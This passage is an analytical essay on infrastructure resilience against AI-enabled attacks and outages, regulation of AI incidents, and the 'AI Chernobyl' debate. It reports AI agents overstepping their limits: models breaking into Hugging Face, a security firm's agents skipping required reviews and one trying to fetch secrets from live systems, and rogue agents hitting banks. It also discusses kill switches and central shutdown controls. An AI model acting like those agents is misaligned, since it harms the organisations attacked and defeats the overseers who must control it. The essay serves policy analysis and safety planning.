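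But the owner then has two products to maintain. Suppose a water company has 60 working days a year for testing security fixes, each product needs 20 fixes, and each fix takes two days to test. Testing takes 40 days for one product but 80 for two, so a quarter of the fixes go in late or untested, and the company may have made both halves of its system easier to attack. A small owner may do better with a different and very simple backup, such as the float switch on the town's water tank, which has no software to update.

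### Control that survives a lost connection

A controller that takes instructions from a data centre can detect when those instructions stop and switch to a local rule, such as keeping the tank between 60 and 90 percent full. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating electricity after losing contact with the grid operators, and virtual computers already running at AWS kept running during its outage.

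Local control needs equipment on site that stores the necessary data and can check passwords without the data centre. How long a site can run this way depends on how quickly its instructions go out of date. A pump can run on an old target for weeks, while a list of containers to move is useless after a few hours.

The local rule also has to be harmless when every machine follows it at once, unlike the disconnection rules of Spanish generators. When the machines reconnect, 6,000 controllers calling the centre in the same second may overload it, much as the expired leases overloaded AWS. If each controller instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the centre receives about ten calls a second.

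### Manual operation and the skills it needs

Operators working by hand restored power in Ukraine and kept water flowing in several Minnesota towns. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why manual control becomes a weaker safeguard as automation improves. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, including the hardest task, taking over when the automation fails. By then the operators are out of practice and know little about what the process has been doing. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never take control.

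Later studies broadly support her, though some skills fade more than others. When Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator, the pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after doctors at Polish clinics began using AI during colonoscopies, they detected precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than before when they worked without it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

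These findings suggest that drills at power and water companies should include working out what state the plant is in, as well as turning valves. Regular practice need not reduce output much. A plant that runs by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, at 40 percent of its normal output, loses about 0.7 percent of its yearly output. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. A plant that has cut its night shift from ten people to two can't run by hand, however skilled those two are.

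### Restarting from nothing

After a total blackout, such as the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025, operators restart the grid from the few power stations that can start without outside electricity, such as hydroelectric plants or stations with their own diesel generators. They energise a line, connect customers in small blocks, start the next station, and join the separate powered areas once these are synchronised.

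Any of these steps can fail. After a long outage, refrigerators and heaters all switch on together, so a district that normally draws 20 megawatts might briefly draw 40. If a 100-megawatt station already supplies 70, connecting that district would overload the station and black out the whole island again. Keeping stations ready costs money every year, as do batteries for the telephones that operators use to coordinate. Operators can rehearse only parts of the procedure, because a full rehearsal would require blacking out the country.

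HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) describes NCSC guidance of 1 October that advises a company that has lost all its computers to recover first to "minimum viable operations" and rebuild the rest later. A water company would restore pumping and water tests before billing. It would also check in advance for circular dependencies, such as a recovery plan stored only on the email server. Many companies are not that well prepared. In a Make UK survey cited in Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, 30 percent of British manufacturers had experienced a cyber incident in their own business or supply chain within a year, and only half of those had a response plan.

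### Should there be a central off-switch?

In September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's amendment to create such powers, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking access at home would not prevent misuse abroad.

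TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, adds the engineering objection that stopping everything to halt one agent could do more harm than the agent, because large organisations run thousands of models and services on shared infrastructure. The article recommends being able to revoke one system's access without affecting the others. It also argues that no shutdown power would have prevented the year's AI intrusions. That is probably right, but a quick shutdown could still have limited an attack already under way, if someone had noticed it.

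A switch that can stop 1,000 pump houses is a single point of failure and an obvious target. If the pumps stop on command, an attacker can defeat the switch by blocking the command. If they stop unless the centre keeps renewing its permission, blocking its messages won't keep them running, but any outage at the centre stops every pump. Switches at each site avoid both problems but are much slower to use. For machines that people depend on, a reasonable compromise may be a central command that needs two people's approval and moves the machines to local control without stopping them. It would be useless if an attacker had also corrupted the local control.

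### An automated port

A hypothetical port shows how the safeguards combine. It has ten electric cranes that together unload 200 containers an hour, and 60 driverless carriers that take them to the yard. Software in a distant data centre decides where each container goes. A server at the port stores a map of the yard and the next four hours of jobs. The cranes and carriers come from different suppliers and use separate networks. The cranes have spring-loaded brakes, and the carriers have stop buttons. The port also has a diesel generator and enough ordinary trucks and trained drivers to move 50 containers an hour.

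If the port loses the cloud, the carriers work through their stored jobs for four hours and unload 800 containers. Drivers then take over with the trucks. The port can't release containers to customers without the central records, so the yard fills up. Even though every machine still works, unloading stops after 28 hours if the yard had room for 2,000 containers at the start.

When the port loses power, the brakes hold the cranes' loads in the air, and the carriers use their batteries to reach parking spaces away from the emergency road. The 2-megawatt generator can run the lights, the server and two cranes, which unload 40 containers an hour. Together these need 1 megawatt, which leaves 1 megawatt for the port's 400 refrigerated containers. The containers need 1.2 megawatts, so staff have to cool them in turns.

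**A malicious update.** Attackers break into the carriers' supplier and add code that stays inactive for two weeks. The port tests each update on six carriers for only one week, so it notices nothing. When all 60 carriers start driving erratically, staff press the stop buttons, which cut the motors directly. Rollback may not work because the malicious code could have damaged the old version. The stopped carriers block the lanes. Three tow trucks, each taking 20 minutes per carrier, need six hours and 40 minutes to clear them. The trucks can then start, provided someone has checked the yard map against the actual containers.

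| Safeguard | Cloud lost | Power lost | Malicious update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged release and rollback | No help | No help | Fails |
| Separate networks | No help | No help | Protect the cranes |
| Hardware safety layer | Works | Works | Works |
| Different suppliers | No help | No help | Cranes still run |
| Local control | Four hours | Works on batteries and generator | Fails on the carriers |
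| Manual operation | Until the yard is full | At two cranes | After towing |
| Generator | Not needed | Runs two cranes | Not needed |

The hardware layer works in all three cases, but it prevents only injuries and damage. Manual operation is the only safeguard that can keep containers moving in all three, though at no more than a quarter of the normal rate. An accountant could easily consider this safeguard wasteful in a port that has run automatically for years.

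### What European law requires

Several European laws now require operators to prepare for failures of this kind. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and water to manage cyber risks, keep backups and check their suppliers. They must also give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A companion directive on critical entities covers physical threats such as floods and sabotage, and requires operators to assess how much they depend on other sectors. Such an assessment would have been useful to Heathrow. In finance, the DORA regulation also requires tests and incident reports, and places critical technology suppliers under direct oversight.

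Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. This could matter a great deal for monoculture, because the manufacturer of a pump controller used in 1,000 towns may learn of an attack on one in time to warn the other 999.

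The EU's AI Act classifies AI as "high-risk" when it is intended for sensitive uses, such as safety components of critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system is robust. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For AI safety functions inside regulated products, including some industrial equipment, the date is August 2028, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, which bases it on guidance for Northern Ireland.

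The term "safety component" may leave a gap. The Act's preamble describes these components as parts that protect infrastructure or people but that the system doesn't need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A model that chooses the pump's target might therefore fall outside the rules, even though a wrong target can empty the tank.

The Act has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", based on what a model can do rather than where people use it. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models already have to assess risks, protect the models and report serious incidents.

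| Rule | Status in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws, many of them late |
| Critical-entities directive | Countries had to identify operators by July 2026; an operator's duties start ten months after it receives notice |
| DORA | In force since January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting in force; main product requirements from December 2027 |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | In force since August 2025 |
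| AI Act, infrastructure safety components | Planned for December 2027 |
| UK network and information systems rules of 2018 | In force |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament |
| US reporting law for critical infrastructure | Duty starts with CISA's final rule |

### Britain's bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend Britain's 2018 rules. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After it becomes law, the bill will come into force in phases (ADS's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*).

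The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover larger data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers", which partly answers Tuncdogan's complaint that digital companies are missing from national lists. According to Felix's *Building a resilient nation*, the version introduced to Parliament would require a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and would set fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of global turnover. Travers Smith, in *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, considers the bill narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about security measures.

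One provision deals directly with simultaneous failure. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, companies that remotely control household appliances would come under the rules if the appliances draw 300 megawatts or more in total. That is about 100,000 heat pumps at 3 kilowatts each. Adding up the appliances avoids the gap left by reporting thresholds for individual power plants. But ten companies that each control 200 megawatts with the same software would still all be exempt.

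One objection in evidence submitted to the UK Parliament is that regulators could designate a critical supplier without imposing any baseline duties on it, which would leave the risk of relying on a few suppliers unaddressed by default. The government plans to set those duties later through regulations, so the value of designation depends on rules that don't exist yet. Finance is further ahead, as the Treasury designated four large cloud and technology providers as critical third parties in July 2026 and has since added five more suppliers, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Regulators oversee only the services these companies provide to the financial sector.

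### American rules

The United States regulates cybersecurity sector by sector. Large grid operators must follow security standards. After the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered major pipeline companies to separate their networks so that fuel could keep flowing when office computers were compromised. The requirements for water systems are much weaker. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, then withdrew the order after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

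A 2022 law requires critical-infrastructure companies to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once a final rule from CISA takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026.

Courts can also create duties. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By similar reasoning, a court might hold a supplier liable for sending an untested update to all its customers at once, even if its competitors did the same.

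### Who should report an AI incident?

When an AI agent breaks into a water company, the company sees the damage, but the agent's developer is more likely to know the cause. Most reporting rules, however, apply to the company. On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI minister promised Parliament a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider strengthening the bill (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). According to IT Pro, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement placed no obligation on AI developers and that only victims might have to report incidents.

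A week later the government proposed an amendment intended to help it find out how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to come later (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). According to Miller's *Cyber security*, the resulting clause lets officials ask for details of an incident if it happened because people had lost oversight or control of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

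Miller, who works for an AI security company and so has an interest here, thinks the clause misses the most useful cases. His firm found its own agents skipping required reviews, and one tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the defences stopped it. No incident resulted, so reporting it would be voluntary at most. But near misses are common even in systems that never have a disaster, so a regulator that collects them would need enough staff to tell which ones matter.

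A more demanding proposal comes from Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. It borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and has three parts:

1. Before releasing an advanced model to the public, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a non-expert find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions.
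2. Any event that weakens such a claim counts as an incident, whether or not it does harm. The developer must report it within 24 hours, and a government agency can coordinate an emergency response.
3. The agency investigates the cause and can require all relevant developers, not only the one that reported, to improve their safeguards.

This definition solves Miller's problem with near misses, and the third part would let other developers learn from one company's incident before they have their own. But a developer that makes vague claims would have little to report. The proposal also covers only models released to the public, but an unreleased model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. Developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use, as Ortega notes, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that they should.

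International rules are at an earlier stage. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* proposes four principles for the G20 to adopt during Britain's 2027 presidency. One is that developers should report incidents quickly. The principles are negotiating aims and create no duties.

### Do the rules work?

There is little direct evidence yet that these laws have prevented or shortened outages, partly because many of the duties are new. In October 2026, British financial firms reported the second-highest monthly number of cyber incidents in five years, but incident counts can't show whether the laws are working, because a rise could mean more attacks, better reporting or both.

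Inspections are more informative, and they suggest that written requirements achieve little by themselves. Most of the American water systems inspected by May 2024 were violating existing requirements. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A company could likewise file every NIS2 document on time without ever testing whether its plant can run manually.

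Regulators could learn more by measuring recovery directly. They could disconnect a sample of pump houses from their data centre, with a day's notice and staff standing by, and record how many kept supplying water and for how long. Towns whose pump houses failed would discover the problem while staff were there to reconnect them. Repeating the test every few years would show whether new duties had made a difference.

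## Does the Chernobyl comparison fit AI?

Many rules for AI incidents are still proposals, and some people in the industry think governments won't go much further until there is a disaster. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has repeatedly described a conversation with the head of a leading AI company. In February 2026 he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that this executive regarded a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate".

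Russell hasn't named the executive, so the story rests on his word. A press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), gives a fuller version, in which the executive feared such an event but thought that any company head who tried to slow down would lose the job.

The historian Nils Gilman goes further in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, concluding that the industry's leadership as a whole has accepted that it needs a disaster. Russell's account doesn't support that. He attributes the view to one executive, and he has heard from several others that they wish they could stop.

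### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in November 2025 that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment" to understand the dangers of AI, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025). A year later, in an interview with The Guardian that Khaama Press dates to 3 November 2026, he predicted one, giving as examples an AI-enabled attack on the power supply and an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week. The Hungarian news site 444 reported that he expected such an event that year or the next, thought society would recover from it, and compared that summer's incidents involving AI agents to Three Mile Island.

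Axios reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after a catastrophe. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, according to Ya Libnan's repost of the report, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). OpenAI confirmed it rehearses a range of scenarios but said they "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

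Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called this "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Notch was objecting to the swarm scenario, so he might not say the same about a blackout.

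Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, said that the Hindenburg disaster turned airships into "a dead technology" and that AI runs a similar risk (Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*). The Hindenburg was a German airship that burned in 1937, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. But airships already had a strong rival in aeroplanes, which began regular transatlantic passenger services two years later. AI has no such substitute, so a disaster seems more likely to restrict it than to end its use.

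### How likely is a disaster on that schedule?

None of these forecasts includes a probability, and the events they describe differ in scale. Russell told Gilman that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost roughly a trillion dollars. The death toll is a projection of eventual deaths. In the 2025 interview, his scenarios ranged from thousands to millions of deaths. Hinton's week without payments could fulfil his forecast and still be far less severe than what Russell has in mind.

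The insurance claims discussed earlier offer a rough yardstick. They suggest that a cyber event costing at least $20 billion happens about once in 28 years, and one costing at least $200 billion about once in 206 years. Hinton's forecast covers about 14 months. At those rates, the chance of at least one such event in that time is:

- about 4 percent for $20 billion or more
- about 0.6 percent for $200 billion or more

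Events of the smaller size would have to become about 17 times as frequent to have an even chance of happening, and events of the larger size about 120 times as frequent. These rates are very uncertain and come from claims that predate the AI models of 2026. A blackout of a few hours might also cost much less than $20 billion. Still, anyone who thinks a $200 billion attack is more likely than not by the end of 2027 is assuming an enormous increase in risk, and the insiders' expectations alone aren't evidence of that increase.

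Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. Russell rejects this in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, partly because Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, was warning of human extinction before the company existed. This is a fair defence of Altman's sincerity about extinction, but it has little bearing on whether anonymous insiders can predict a cyberattack to within six months.

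### Where the comparison holds

The closest parallel is a hidden flaw shared by many systems. All reactors of Chernobyl's type had the same control rod defect, which their operators didn't know about, and all copies of an AI model share whatever tendencies training has produced. The flaw may be harder to diagnose in AI, because Soviet engineers could measure and explain the effect of the rods, while a model's developers often can't tell which of its parameters cause a bad action.

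Both cases also had precursors. Chernobyl followed a 1975 accident near Leningrad, and OpenAI missed warning signs before its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published an account within weeks, but the staff of other Soviet reactors never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident. Hinton's comparison with Three Mile Island is reasonable if he means a public warning, though that accident also destroyed a reactor.

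Secrecy is only a partial parallel, because the Soviet authorities hid the danger itself, while AI companies warn of it publicly. Anthropic even listed existential risks to humanity in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. But outsiders lack detail about the models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which a measure of how much developers disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. The manager of a water plant can do very little with a general warning about risks to humanity, but could act on a report that a particular model ignores its limits when a sensor fails.

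The pressure to keep going is at least as strong in AI. Russell believes each of the leading chief executives wants to "disarm", but investors would fire anyone who did so alone (The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The Soviet government could have ordered all its Chernobyl-type reactors to stop, but nobody can give that order to every AI developer in the world, so in this respect the problem is harder in AI.

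### Where it breaks down

Chernobyl was a single explosion at one site, whereas an AI disaster might stop thousands of pumps or freeze thousands of bank accounts, each managed by a different organisation. The CrowdStrike outage is a better model for such a disaster.

Software is also easier to repair than a reactor. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw every copy at once, although retraining the model safely takes longer. Open-weight models lack this advantage. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises an interview in which Russell warned that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and nobody can recall it. He suggested building a lock into computer chips instead, but this would not affect chips already in use.

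Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout from Chernobyl within two days, and it clearly came from a reactor. The cause of an AI disaster could remain unclear for much longer. In a crisis exercise by the think tank RAND, participants had to advise the US president on a cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set about a week later.

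People may also disagree about what AI did even when the facts are fairly simple. Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios report says that a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of South Korean bank customers. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, which retells the same report, says that "rogue AI agents" hit two of the banks. The first version describes a person using AI to commit a crime, while the second describes AI acting outside human control, and they would lead to different laws.

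The computer scientist Cal Newport describes an agent as an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next and blindly carries out the answer. After a disaster, people who accept that description would look at whoever wrote the program and gave it access, while people who think agents have goals of their own would look at how the model was trained. A backlash against AI in general probably requires most people to accept the second kind of explanation.

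Another difference is that the Chernobyl reactor had no adversary. After engineers changed the rods, nobody was looking for another way to make the reactors explode. With AI, a repair that would prevent an exact repeat of an accident may only make attackers choose a different route. Safety tests before a model's release are also less informative, because attackers will look for whatever the tests missed.

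The harm would also be different. Forty years later, people still can't live in much of the area around Chernobyl, whereas a bank can restore its records from a backup. A cyberattack could still kill people, though, and the deaths could be hard to detect. Russell expects them mostly among people who depend on hospitals, deliveries of medicine and other basic services. Suppose 10,000 people die in a country in a normal week and a week-long outage raises this by 2 percent. The extra 200 deaths would exceed the toll of most plane crashes, but cold weather or a flu outbreak can change weekly deaths by more than that.

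An engineered pathogen, Russell's other scenario, would be neither local nor reversible. The fear it would cause is closer to Chernobyl's, but COVID-19 is a better guide to the possible harm.

### What followed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The executive in Russell's story assumes that a disaster would bring good rules, and the history of nuclear power gives him some support. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they realised that an accident at one badly run plant could close well-run plants too. The institute sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each member. Membership was voluntary, but a federal regulator with the power to shut plants backed the institute.

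Chernobyl led to similar cooperation between countries. In September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one on quickly notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries respond to one. Plant operators founded a worldwide association for peer review in 1989. Governments took until 1994 to adopt a convention on the safety of the plants themselves, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

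The strictest responses to Chernobyl did not necessarily target the most dangerous reactors. Italy closed its nuclear plants after Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, though none of the plants was of the Chernobyl type. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000. An AI disaster could similarly lead one country to impose strict rules on careful companies while the model that did the damage stays in use in another.

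Fear of accidents also slowed the building of reactors, though it wasn't the only cause. American utilities had been cancelling orders for years before Three Mile Island because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than they expected.

Critics of the retreat from nuclear power argue that it killed more people than the accidents did, because power companies burned more coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity within a few years. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from pollution by coal plants. At that rate, the shutdown would cause more deaths in four years than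 the 4,000 that UN agencies projected among the people most exposed to Chernobyl's radiation.

Both estimates depend on assumptions about which plants would have run and how deadly their smoke is. But the basic argument is sound, because a technology's safety has to be compared with that of whatever replaces it. The argument is harder to apply to AI. Everyone knew that a closed reactor would have produced electricity, but the medicines a restricted AI model might have helped discover are speculative, and so are the attacks it might have helped carry out.

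### Thalidomide

Hinton wants an independent body to test advanced models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines, and he cites thalidomide as the reason. A German company developed this sedative in 1954, and it was sold in more than 40 countries, often without a prescription, including as a remedy for nausea in pregnancy. By some estimates, 12,000 to 20,000 children were born with severe defects and about half of them died in infancy, according to CNews' *«Крестный отец» ИИ грозит в ближайший год глобальным сбоем* (2026). Hinton considers it unacceptable to wait for a product to do harm and then seek compensation, according to Kurir's *Apokaliptično upozorenje slavnog nobelovca*.

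Few of these children were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, did not think the manufacturer had shown that thalidomide was safe. She could demand that evidence under a 1938 law, which Congress had passed after a poisonous liquid medicine killed about 100 people. But the law also let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had to keep asking for more data.

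In October 1962, after the thalidomide scandal, Congress abolished automatic approval of new drugs and required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Much of the law came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over its prices. His bill was in trouble until thalidomide became front-page news. The scandal won the bill the votes it needed, but most of its provisions were older, and the new requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

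Even this success is disputed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. Others point out that the number was already falling before 1962.

AI companies seem to understand that the laws passed after a disaster depend heavily on the bills that already exist when it happens. According to Ya Libnan, their executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to shape the laws that would follow a catastrophe. Existing proposals include a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and a compulsory kill switch. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) notes that some sceptics fear talk of doomsday will produce rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. People who want better rules therefore have good reason to draft them now, even if they think the forecasts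 of catastrophe are wrong.

The history of drug law also weakens the claim that AI needs its own disaster first. Russell proposes that developers show a model is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines already must. Those industries learned from deaths their products caused, but legislators can copy the resulting rules. It may be much harder to decide what would count as proof of safety for an AI model, and a disaster wouldn't make that easier to settle.

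### Disasters that changed little

In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. The authorities evacuated thousands of people but kept the cause secret for three decades, so no public debate or foreign pressure followed.

The American response to the events of 2026 has been mixed. According to Gilman, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after its release because of the model's hacking abilities, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an expert quoted by Common Dreams asked what more evidence people needed, "absent a significant real-world incident". The White House had the leading companies promise to police themselves. But Russell told Gilman that officials had begun to discuss a regulator like the FDA, which would have been unthinkable six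 months earlier.

Thalidomide and Three Mile Island had visible harm or danger, an identifiable cause and an agency that could enforce new rules. An AI disaster with scattered victims and a disputed cause would lack at least two of these. But a handful of cases can't show how often disasters lead to reform, and the selection is probably biased because people remember the disasters that produced famous laws.

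### Hoping for a disaster

Gilman objects to an industry that is "hoping for a survivable catastrophe" because this seems easier to achieve than governing in advance. Predicting or preparing for a disaster is different from hoping for one. A company does nothing wrong by rehearsing its response to a blackout, but hoping for a blackout means counting on the deaths of hospital patients who never agreed to this and don't profit from the AI race.

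The executive could reply that a small disaster is better than the end of humanity. That is true if those are the only choices and the small disaster reliably prevents the large one. But if a disaster raised the chance of adequate rules from 20 to 50 percent, to use invented numbers, then half the time thousands of people would die and the rules still wouldn't come. Someone who sees a benefit in the disaster also has less reason to prevent it, which is worrying in a person whose company might cause it.

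Altman has made a similar-sounding argument, but it is based on the technology's benefits rather than on harm leading to regulation. According to ČT24's *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“*, he told Politico that the world should accept that some bad things will happen for the sake of those benefits. The objection about consent applies to both arguments.

Russell puts most of the responsibility on governments. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone's lives. If competition prevents the executives from stopping alone, they are partly excused for continuing, but they can still publicly ask for regulation, and several now do. A reader commenting on Gilman's essay warns that governments that have neglected and underfunded their ability to regulate may not be able to do it well the day after a catastrophe.
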